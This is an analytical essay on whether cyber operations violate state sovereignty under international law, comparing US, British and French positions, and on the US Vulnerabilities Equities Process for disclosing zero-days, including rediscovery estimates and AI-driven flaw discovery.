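If sovereignty is a rule, the operation may be unlawful, depending on the threshold for a violation. The best-known attempt to define that threshold is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of existing law by nineteen experts. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, and Liis Vihul, its managing editor, explain in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that the experts agreed an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or forces the victim to make physical repairs, such as replacing hard drives, to get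 a system working again. They could not agree about milder effects, so the one-day outage falls in the disputed area.

The experts also agreed that a state violates sovereignty by interfering with another government's inherent functions, or by taking them over, even if nothing breaks. The host government could therefore argue that shutting down a terrorist site is police work, which only its own officers may do on its territory. Under the stricter French position of 2019, the operators would probably violate sovereignty as soon as they gained access.

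If the operation was unlawful, the host government may demand reparation and take countermeasures, and the United States would have needed consent or some legal justification beforehand. It could not have justified the operation as a countermeasure, even if a hostile government had rented the server, because a state may direct countermeasures only at the state that wronged it, and the host had not wronged the United States.

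### The Pentagon's change of position

In the 1999 assessment of information operations, the Pentagon's lawyers wrote that an unauthorized intrusion into another nation's computers "may very well end up being regarded as a violation" of its sovereignty. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) concludes that the department then took the rule against violating sovereignty for granted and was unsure only which operations would break it. The assessment does take the rule for granted when it discusses foreign aircraft and warships. But on cyber operations, the lawyers were mostly predicting how other governments would react. They warned that a victim "could well take the position" that an attack violated its sovereignty, without conceding that the victim would be right.

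A different view became public in 2016, when Colonel Gary Corn, the staff judge advocate (chief lawyer) of Cyber Command, spoke on a conference panel. That November Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, was more cautious. He said that remote operations on foreign computers were not unlawful in themselves, but that some could be unlawful even without amounting to force. According to Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, Egan thought that states would eventually settle which operations were lawful through their practice and their sense of legal obligation.

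On 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump's first inauguration, the Pentagon's General Counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, sent the heads of the combatant commands and senior lawyers across the department a memorandum on the international law of military cyber operations, including sovereignty. The memorandum was unclassified and circulated widely abroad until the department restricted it to internal use. Outsiders therefore infer its position mainly from an article that Corn published later that year with Robert Taylor, a former principal deputy general counsel of the department. They wrote in a personal capacity, but Schmitt and Vihul thought it reasonable to assume, given Corn's and Taylor's posts, that their views matched the Pentagon's.

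O'Connor's successor, Paul Ney, gave the public version on 2 March 2020 at Cyber Command's legal conference. The published text, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, finds too little consistent state practice based on a sense of legal duty to conclude that customary international law generally prohibits operations in another state's territory that fall short of a use of force or prohibited intervention. Ney's office had already applied this view when reviewing operations, so it was affecting what Cyber Command could do before the speech.

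Ney claimed only that not every infringement of sovereignty is unlawful, so some may be. He also said that his lawyers take other states' sovereignty into account and that the department was still studying the matter.

His use of evidence is more questionable. He wrote that the Pentagon recognized this legal proposition in 2018 when it adopted a strategy of disrupting hostile activity at its source abroad. A military strategy is odd evidence of what the law permits, although customary law does grow partly out of what states do. A command that operates abroad often enough therefore helps create the practice that its own lawyers can later cite.

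Caroline Krass, the next General Counsel to speak at length on the subject, neither repeated nor withdrew Ney's view. In April 2023 she told the same conference only that states must take each other's sovereignty into account, before turning to intervention and countermeasures, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*. The Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel's Cyber Law Address* (2023) notes that her remarks built on the American contribution to a 2021 UN compendium. In that contribution, the United States kept Egan's middle position and accepted that some operations could be unlawful without amounting to force or intervention. The government as a whole thus never clearly adopted Corn and Taylor's argument.

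### The case against a rule, step by step

Corn and Taylor's *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* starts from a presumption that states are free to act. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. On this view, anyone who claims that sovereignty forbids an operation must find the prohibition in a treaty or in custom. Spector's *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* quotes another passage of the same judgment, which reverses the presumption for acts on foreign soil. A state may not exercise its power there in any form unless a rule permits it. This is a good answer but a limited one, because the case concerned a collision between two ships, and the judges had no reason to consider whether a command sent from one country to a machine in another counts as exercising power there.

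Corn and Taylor next argue from espionage. States have always sent agents secretly into each other's territory and punished the spies they catch, but international law does not prohibit spying as such. If secret entry by a human agent is lawful, secret entry by software should be too, unless it does something that another rule forbids.

Schmitt and Vihul reply that espionage, if lawful, would be an exception to territorial sovereignty, and an exception presupposes a rule. They also doubt that the exception exists, because states spy without claiming a right to. They quote the lawyer Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1962 that the practice is accompanied "not by a sense of right but by a sense ...". Their reply does not settle whether espionage is lawful. But even if copying files is lawful because all states do it, that does not show that switching off a server is lawful, since it is a different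 act with a much thinner record of state practice.

The third premise is that sovereignty works differently in different places. No state may claim outer space. Flying into foreign airspace without permission is a serious violation, but many ships may pass through foreign coastal waters without it. Corn and Taylor infer that no universal rule exists and that states must work out a regime for cyberspace, as they did for the air and the sea.

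Schmitt and Vihul draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. States had to create a right of passage for ships because foreign vessels would otherwise have had no right to enter their waters, and they needed a treaty to put outer space beyond national claims. Schmitt and Vihul also give the example of a Russian military aircraft that briefly flies across a corner of Estonia. No state treats that as force or coercion, but it still violates Estonian sovereignty.

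Corn and Taylor say that the cases in which courts found violations of sovereignty involved a substantial military presence, control of territory or violence, and so concerned more serious conduct than remote hacking. But in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters, without finding a use of force or intervention. In 2015 the court found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on its land, and declined to decide whether this was also a use of force. Spector adds that in 1986 the court held that unarmed American flights over Nicaragua violated its sovereignty, without relying on the prohibition of force for that finding.

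These rulings seriously weaken the claim that sovereignty forbids nothing beyond force and intervention. They are less useful for deciding the server case, because each concerned ships, aircraft or soldiers that had physically entered another country's territory. Spector accepts that the existence of a rule is only the start of the inquiry, and the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts could not say where the rule begins to apply to remote operations.

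Corn and Taylor end with a practical argument about the Islamic State group, which used servers in many countries, often without the governments' knowledge. If the United States had to ask each government first, it could lose secrecy and speed, and the group might move before anyone acted. Corn and Taylor conclude that a state may attack the accounts and servers of widely recognized terrorists abroad without consent, as long as the effects on other systems are minimal.

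Schmitt and Vihul partly agree about the result. They think a state could reasonably defend many such operations even under a rule of sovereignty, since the operations cause no physical damage. But they warn that other governments could claim any such permission too. China's 2015 counterterrorism law defines terrorism so loosely that it could cover peaceful dissent, and Chinese operators could use the same argument to disable a dissident's website on an American server. The limitation to "widely recognized" terrorists has no obvious legal basis.

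Schmitt and Vihul also think Corn and Taylor's position is inconsistent, because Corn and Taylor say that every cyber operation should take sovereignty into account but deny that sovereignty can make one unlawful. That criticism seems hasty, because governments weigh many things that do not bind them. A planner could treat another country's sovereignty as a reason for caution but not as a legal bar.

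On the general question, the critics have the stronger argument. They also had a stake in it, since Schmitt and Vihul had produced the *Tallinn Manual* and Spector was one of its experts. The other side's strongest remaining point is that states have said so little about remote operations in particular. Ney emphasized this in 2020, arguing that states cannot share a view that all such operations are illegal when many of them have stayed publicly silent about countless known intrusions. But a government that hacks others has its own reasons to stay silent when it becomes a victim, so its silence is weak evidence of what it thinks the law allows.

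### How far the operators' lawyers moved the American position

The American record comes closer than anything from the UN talks to showing that an offensive agency influenced a legal position. Corn, the command's lawyer, voiced the new view before the department's General Counsel put it in a memorandum, and he then defended it in a journal. Ney later thanked Corn and nine others for help with the published speech.

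Corn and Taylor say openly what operators would lose under a strict rule. Schmitt and Vihul go further and suspect that the two denied the rule outright, rather than stressing its vagueness, "presumably to preserve the DoD's operational leeway". A vague rule would have served the command fairly well, but an operation in a grey area could still draw accusations if it came to light, and denying the rule reduces that risk further.

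The timing also fits, because in late 2016 Cyber Command was attacking the Islamic State group's propaganda on servers outside the war zone, which is the situation that Corn and Taylor describe. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the CIA, the State Department and the FBI had wanted to warn the countries hosting the servers, and that the Pentagon had resisted. This dispute over a real operation is better evidence than a journal article, although the government did notify some of the hosts.

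There is not enough public evidence to say that Corn persuaded O'Connor. The memorandum remains restricted, and nobody has published the drafts or the advice behind it. O'Connor may have asked her department's lawyers for an answer and found it convincing, or reached the same view independently. Corn may equally have been describing in public a position that others in the Pentagon had already formed. Military institutions were also divided. Schmitt argued the other side while holding a chair at the US Naval War College and a post at West Point.

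The United States might have preferred this position even without an influential cyber command, because it had more capability to protect than anyone else. But if intrusions that fall short of coercion are lawful, Washington cannot call them unlawful when Russia or China carries them out, and it cannot answer them with countermeasures. Ney's speech suggests why the Pentagon minded this less than others might. He said that operators often cannot show in time that an intrusion was unlawful or which state was behind it, and so could not use countermeasures anyway. A lawyer serving those operators would prefer a reading of the law under which their operations do not have to qualify as countermeasures.

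The Pentagon lawyers' influence seems to have been limited to their own department. They obtained a reading they could apply in their own reviews, but the United States still used the State Department's more open formula in what it told the UN.

### Britain says there is no rule

Britain stated its position through a minister, Attorney General Jeremy Wright, in a speech on 23 May 2018. Wright considered activity that affects another state's territorial sovereignty but falls below the threshold of intervention. Some had argued for a specific rule against interfering with another state's networks without its consent, but Wright said the government's position was that there is "no such rule as a matter of current international law". The Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the United Kingdom (2018)* reproduces the passage. Ney later cited the speech as similar to the Pentagon's view, though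 the British position is more categorical.

The statement suited GCHQ, whose director had disclosed six weeks earlier that it had run a major offensive campaign against the Islamic State group. The National Cyber Force did not yet exist. But Wright was legal adviser to the whole government, and no public record shows who drafted the passage or which agencies commented on it. The evidence that an operational lawyer helped shape the statement is therefore much weaker than in the American case.

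Britain has since kept its conclusion but softened its tone. In June 2021 it told the UN that the general concept of sovereignty does not provide "a sufficient or clear basis" for a further prohibition on cyber conduct. It added that differences on such issues should not stop states from agreeing that a particular operation was unlawful, as the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)* records.

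Braverman, the next Attorney General to address the subject, tried to show in her May 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* how much the ban on intervention could cover without relying on sovereignty. She argued that coercion can include depriving a state of control over matters that are its own to decide, as well as forcing its government into a particular act. She gave examples in energy, medical care, the economy and elections, including operations that stop hospital computers or cut off power to homes. On this reading, switching off the terrorist group's server would remain lawful, but switching off one used to dispatch ambulances could be a prohibited intervention.

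This limits British operators too, at least in peacetime. But in the same speech Braverman praised the National Cyber Force and said that democratic states must be able to use offensive cyber capabilities lawfully. She ruled out targets that Britain would probably not want to attack in peacetime anyway, and left it free to secretly disrupt criminals, terrorists and hostile hackers.

The Pentagon was warier of the broad reading. Krass described a similar view in 2023, without endorsing it, and cautioned that a test based only on loss of control could make any disruptive operation unlawful if it affected certain state activities. A government that does not treat sovereignty as a binding rule still has to decide how broadly to interpret the ban on intervention, and its operators have an interest in that decision too.

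### France and the count of states

France is the obvious test of the agency-interest explanation, because its defence ministry has offensive units and wrote the national legal position itself. In January 2019 the minister, Florence Parly, introduced a new military cyber strategy that disclosed parts of France's doctrine for offensive operations for the first time, according to War on the Rocks' *A Close Look at France’s New Military Cyber Strategy*. On 9 September the ministry published its legal position, which declared that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems "constitutes a breach of sovereignty", as does any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)* gives the text in English. Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) reads this as covering any penetration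 of a system, even one that has no effects.

An armed forces ministry with offensive units chose nearly the strictest reading of sovereignty available. This suggests that such units either do not always press for legal freedom or do not always get it.

However, the case is weaker than it looks. The peacetime part of the French Ministry of the Armies' *Droit international appliqué aux opérations dans le cyberespace* (2019) discusses operations against France, from the victim's point of view. A broad view of what counts as a breach gives France more occasions for countermeasures, and the ministry reserved the right to take them, in some cases without warning. It also reserved the right to decide how serious each breach is. French operators can therefore justify many of their own operations as responses to breaches by others.

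The rule would restrict French operations in countries that have done France no wrong, such as the one hosting the terrorist group's server. If the French applied the same logic to themselves, much of their own spying would be unlawful. A state that expects to keep its intrusions secret may not mind these limits much. The ministry evidently saw no conflict between the rule and its military plans, since the announcement in Theatrum Belli's *La France s’engage à promouvoir un cyberespace* presented the legal paper as following from the offensive doctrine.

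The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organizations that have published some view of how international law applies in cyberspace. Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, sorts the views into three models, and several governments say that sovereignty applies without saying whether a cyber operation can breach it.

The clearest recent count of national positions, reported in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, is an analysis of NATO's 32 members by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu at the alliance's cyber defence centre. By early 2026, 17 allies had issued their own positions and another ten were covered only by a 2024 European Union declaration. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule, while Britain,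 with some support from the United States, treats it as a principle. Most would probably still agree that substantial physical damage breaches sovereignty and that negligible effects do not, and would judge cases in between individually.

Outside NATO, Brazil calls sovereignty a standalone rule in a statement quoted by the Cyber Law Toolkit. The African Union adopted a common position in 2024 under which any unauthorized access by a state to another state's systems is unlawful. Few of its 55 members have much offensive capability for such a rule to restrict.

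Britain is the only state whose government has flatly denied the rule. The United States leans towards the British view without fully adopting it, and most governments that have clearly taken a side accept a rule in some form. Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, sets the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) against the emerging consensus. But New Zealand accepted a rule of territorial sovereignty in 2020, and Canada did so in 2022. Canada's signals intelligence agency had held legal authority for offensive operations since 2019, so that authority and close partnership with the NSA and GCHQ were not enough to lead Canada to the British position.

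## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

UN norms and interpretations of international law restrict what an agency may do to a foreign target, but a government can also restrict its agencies' tools. The United States does this through the VEP, which governs the disclosure of zero-days. The offensive agencies take part in the process, so it gives a closer view of their influence than the UN talks do, although most of its records are secret.

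The White House's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), sets out the current rules. It makes disclosure the default unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding need to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress's approval.

### From submission to annual review

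Suppose NSA researchers discover a flaw in a popular email server that lets an intruder read messages without a password. If the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, the NSA must submit it to the process as soon as practicable. The submission describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing or restricting it. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies and asks whether they have an "equity", meaning a stake in the outcome. The Department of Homeland Security might claim one because federal offices run the server, and the FBI might because it wants to use the flaw in an investigation.

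Each agency that claims a stake has five business days to accept or reject the NSA's recommendation. If any rejects it, the agencies concerned have seven business days to try to agree. If they fail, they send options to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can meet sooner in an emergency.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the intelligence the flaw could produce and whether operators could get the same information another way. It also considers how relations with companies and allies would change if the government's knowledge became public. Instead of disclosing the flaw fully or staying silent, the board can tell users how to protect themselves without revealing it, restrict how agencies use it, warn allied governments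 in secret or alert the maker indirectly.

If the members cannot reach consensus, they vote on a preliminary determination. It becomes final unless an agency with a stake contests it, in which case the dispute goes up through the National Security Council system. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally informs the maker, within seven business days if possible. If the board chooses restriction, it reviews the flaw every year until the government discloses it or the flaw becomes public or harmless.

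### The board, the secretariat and the exemptions

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part under Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command under Defense. A White House official oversees the process. In 2017 that official was Rob Joyce, the cybersecurity coordinator, who had run Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit.

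The NSA also serves as the secretariat. Its staff receive submissions, notify the other agencies, arrange discussions, keep the records and write the annual report. If another agency finds a flaw in equipment or cryptography that the NSA has certified, it reports the flaw to the NSA, which then submits it.

The charter exempts flaws from the board's decision if they are covered by agreements with partners or tied to sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. Agencies keep their own lists of exempt flaws and report them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are.

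The exemption covers two situations. In the first, a foreign service such as GCHQ shares a flaw on condition that the NSA keeps it secret. If the United States disclosed it anyway, the partner would have good reason to stop sharing. In the second, a company sells a hacking tool under a non-disclosure agreement. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino, California, attack. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit. An agency that wants to avoid review therefore has an incentive to buy the use of a flaw without learning how it works.

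The process also excludes weaknesses that come from bad configuration or from a product designed without security. Operators who enter a network through such weaknesses, or with a stolen password, do not need permission under the VEP.

### From Heartbleed to WannaCry

For years before other departments had a formal say, the NSA decided internally whether to disclose software flaws. In 2008 a directive from President George W. Bush called for a plan to coordinate the government's offensive capabilities with the defence of its own networks. An interagency group then worked out a common procedure, which took effect on 16 February 2010. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, note in *After the Flood* (2026) that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the software's makers.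 If they are right, the NSA had its own reasons to disclose from the start, which counts against treating the VEP as a limit that outsiders forced on it.

The first procedure remained secret and seems to have had little effect for several years. In December 2013 a panel that Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended that the government generally get flaws fixed, and use zero-days only rarely and briefly. In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The government denied this, and on 28 April Daniel published a list of questions that he asked before agreeing to keep a flaw secret. He wrote that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws that left the public unprotected would not serve national security. Later that year he acknowledged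 that agencies had not used the process as fully as they should have.

The most damaging episode became public in August 2016, when an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an intruder run code on an unpatched machine without a password or any action by the user. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

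Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. NotPetya, the GRU's malware, used the same exploit in June.

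If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw several years earlier, far more machines would probably have had the patch by 2017. But WannaCry's victims had already had two months to install it, so disclosure alone would not have saved all of them. The Shadow Brokers also released a finished, reliable tool, which is more useful to a criminal than knowing that a flaw exists. An agency that keeps a flaw secret therefore has to consider both whether someone else will find it and whether it can protect its own exploit from theft.

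The White House published the charter that November. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) attributes the release to allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government withheld, and to general demands for openness. Joyce defended keeping some flaws secret, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his view that agencies need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

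Britain published its own process in November 2018. GCHQ runs it, and its starting assumption is also that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and disagreements go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The centre's chief executive heads a committee above the board, and the hardest cases can reach the foreign secretary. Officials review retained flaws at least once a year, and a judicial commissioner oversees the process. Flaws that a partner has already considered and shared are exempt, as in the United States. The British arrangement gives the defensive side of the signals intelligence agency more authority than its American counterpart has, but gives other ministries less. (China takes a different approach and requires companies to report flaws in their products to the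 government within two days.)

### What the official numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the agency told them and flaws it kept secret for national security reasons. Officials have since shortened the figure to "over 90 percent."

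The figure is hard to interpret because the agency published no total, so it could mean nine undisclosed flaws out of 100 or 90 out of 1,000. It also counts a minor flaw in an obscure program the same as a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue, and the agency may readily disclose minor flaws while keeping serious ones. The NSA also didn't say how long it had used the flaws before reporting them. The EternalBlue flaw would presumably count as disclosed, since the agency eventually told Microsoft about it.

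In December 2019 Congress required annual reports on the process, with some totals unclassified. The first public count covers 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and the board had decided in earlier years to keep the other ten secret. The annual review evidently leads to some disclosures, though makers and users had to wait at least a year for those ten.

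The count did not include the number of flaws the government retained. If 91 percent of that year's new submissions ended in disclosure, it kept about three, and if half did, it kept 29. Neither estimate includes flaws exempt from the process.

Healey made the best-known outside estimate in 2016. He inferred from official statements, budgets and leaked documents that the government probably held dozens of zero-days, not hundreds or thousands, and added only a handful each year. His estimate is compatible with the 2023 figure if the disclosure rate really is high, but the evidence for it is scattered. The Shadow Brokers also showed that a few dozen flaws can do a great deal of damage.

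### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it independently, which is known as rediscovery. If no one else would find the flaw, keeping it secret poses little risk to the public beyond the chance that it is stolen from the NSA, but if a rival service would find it within a month, secrecy leaves Americans exposed to that rival.

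Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different parties find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. From duplicate reports, they estimated that more than one party discovered between 15 and 20 percent of flaws within a year.

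The board may renew a decision to keep a flaw several times, so the total chance of rediscovery can exceed these annual rates. If the chance of rediscovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody finds the flaw in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. The estimates diverge widely over five years, roughly the period for which the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue.

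| Annual rate | Chance of rediscovery in five years | Expected number out of 50 retained flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 13 |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 56% | 28 |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 67% | 34 |

An official could argue from the RAND rate that most retained flaws stay secret long enough to be useful, but at the higher rates someone else probably finds a typical flaw before the fifth annual review.

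Much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. RAND's exploits belonged to professionals who had chosen flaws they could turn into working tools and did not want to report them. The other study used public reports on popular software, where many researchers look for flaws at the same time, often with the same tools and in the hope of a reward. These researchers are more likely to find the same flaws, especially easy ones. An intelligence agency's stockpile is probably closer to RAND's sample, but the agency's targets also use browsers and phones that thousands of people examine.

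Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. RAND could count only flaws that became public, so it would have missed any that a Russian service found and kept secret. In the other sample, makers repaired flaws soon after the first report, which left little time for others to report them. The calculation also assumes a constant annual rate, but RAND's survival estimates suggest that the rate changes, since about a quarter of its exploits did not last 18 months. The risk is probably higher in the first years after discovery than the 5.7 percent figure implies. The board most needs to know how often two governments hold the same flaw, but no published study has measured this.

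### Does the NSA's position tilt the outcome?

Four of the ten members (Defense, the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and Justice) have obvious uses for zero-days. The other six mainly have networks, industries or foreign relations to protect, so the membership list does not show a built-in majority for secrecy. If the NSA wins most of its cases, it must be persuading some of those six.

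The NSA has considerable advantages in the process. It probably finds more flaws than any other member, so it often writes the first description and the first recommendation. Its experts know what intelligence an exploit has produced, while a Commerce official may have a few days to estimate what a repair would be worth to businesses. As the secretariat, the NSA can also influence a decision by choosing which experts to invite or how to summarize a disagreement. There is no public evidence that it has abused this role, and its secure systems and staff who understand the flaws make it suited to the job. But when the process began in 2010, the secretariat was in the NSA's defensive directorate. The agency merged that directorate with its signals intelligence side in 2016, and the 2017 charter assigned the role to the NSA as a whole.

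The fate of proposed reforms is better evidence than which agencies have seats. In June 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cyber officials, recommended publishing the criteria for decisions, reviewing retained flaws periodically and issuing annual reports. The 2017 charter adopted all three proposals, at least in part, but not their proposals to move the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security and to stop agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that keep flaws out of the process. The Trump administration thus accepted the changes that made the process more orderly and visible, and declined the two that would have reduced the offensive agencies' control.

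The PATCH Act, a bill introduced days after WannaCry, would have written the process into law and made Homeland Security the chair. It did not pass, although many bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. When the charter appeared, New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the new information. The group had long wanted reform. No published memo shows the NSA asking the White House to keep the secretariat at the agency, so the pattern is consistent with agency influence but does not prove it.

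Former NSA officials have also argued against a general duty to disclose. Richard Ledgett, who had recently retired as NSA deputy director, argued in August 2017 that rivals would not follow the American example and that WannaCry and NotPetya mostly hit people who had not installed existing updates. Both points are reasonable, but the second also somewhat weakens the case against disclosure. Slow patching lets operators keep using many flaws after disclosure, so they lose less by disclosing than it first appears. SecurityWeek, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, says the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to be exploiting is 43 days, and that organizations fully patch only 26 percent of such flaws.

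The NSA has disclosed some valuable flaws. In January 2020 it announced that it had reported a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates. Windows failed to verify all the mathematical parameters behind certain certificates, so an attacker could forge one that Windows would accept. Malware could then appear to come from a trusted company, and an eavesdropper could impersonate a secure website. An intelligence service would have found many uses for the flaw. It was the first time the agency had publicly taken credit for such a discovery, and in April 2021 Microsoft credited it with finding several flaws in its Exchange email server. In 2019, the defensive arm of Britain's GCHQ had reported BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have spread a worm much as EternalBlue did.

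These disclosures show that the NSA does not hoard every flaw it can. They are weaker evidence about the typical case, because the NSA chose which ones to publicize. The Windows flaw also threatened the Pentagon's own computers, and researchers built working forgeries within about a day of the announcement, which suggests that a rival could have exploited the flaw easily once it noticed the error. The agency's defensive mission and its fear that others will find the same flaw can thus lead it to disclose without outside pressure. It is harder to tell what happens to a flaw that mainly affects foreign equipment, where those motives are weak.

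### AI discovery and the sum

The 2017 studies measured how often people found the same flaws. AI models now search code much faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. More than 50 large organizations took part, with $100 million in credits to spend on the model, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that the researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks.

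Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of ProPublica reported in an August 2026 article, republished by Techdirt, that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in April alone. Those 231 flaws compare with the 39 that the whole US government disclosed in 2023. They also reported that a manager told engineers to treat 31 May as the day when the rest of the world would have caught up, and that by mid-May Microsoft had not yet fixed most of the hundreds of serious flaws Mythos had found across its products.

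Some of the flaws that AI models report are not real. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that only one in five of the flaws Mythos identified there were real, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). But other models are also finding real flaws. Schneier (2026), who co-wrote the 2017 rediscovery study, noted in his May newsletter that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding flaws. A researcher has also found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run privately, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

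Similar models searching the same code should find the same flaws more often than scattered human researchers did, but equal ability does not prove that they will, and these sources do not measure the overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual rate of rediscovery rose to 50 percent. Someone else would then find half of all retained flaws before their first annual review, and 97 percent within five years. The board would have to review each flaw every three months to keep the risk of rediscovery between reviews at about 16 percent, which is within the range that Herr, Schneier and Morris found for a full year.

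Healey and Daniel argue that this surge in flaws requires changes to the process for retaining them. Daniel ran the process and defended it in 2014, so his support for changing it is some evidence that it needs to change. Rapid7, a security company, has also called for an update. The number of flaws alone would strain the existing procedure, because a board that meets monthly, after experts from several agencies have discussed each case, cannot examine hundreds of flaws in a single product. The board would need to decide on whole classes of flaws, or disclose by default and debate only the exceptions.

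The board would also have to judge flaws in combination. One consideration under the charter is whether exploiting a flaw is enough on its own to cause harm. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four minor flaws chained together can be as serious as a major one. A minor flaw that the board let an agency keep secret might be the last one an attacker's AI model needed to complete such a chain.

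It is less clear what the agencies will want. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, operators can replace the ones they give up and have less reason to resist disclosure. But *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who expects software makers to use the same tools to remove flaws before governments can exploit them. The remaining flaws would then become scarcer and more valuable. Because other people's models had missed them, an agency could plausibly argue that the risk of rediscovery was low and that it should keep them.

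These effects may come in sequence. Experts who spoke to Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expected attackers to benefit first, for two or three years, before defenders caught up. One attacker built a working exploit just nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Disclosure is therefore riskier in the short term than it used to be, because attackers can learn where to look from an announcement or a repair while most users are still exposed. This is a reason to prepare the repair quietly with the maker before anyone announces the flaw, not to withhold the flaw from the maker.

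The NSA has reportedly been using Anthropic's Mythos models. If its staff find a zero-day with one of them, the charter applies as it would if they had found it without AI. But an agreement with the model's supplier could again raise the question of exemptions, and outsiders would learn at most a total count.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers. Companies join voluntarily, and officials help confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute repairs. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the NSA's director among its members, alongside the heads of the Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. Civilians therefore have the coordinating role that reformers wanted to take from the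 NSA in the VEP, but only for organizing repairs. The VEP still governs which flaws agencies may keep secret.

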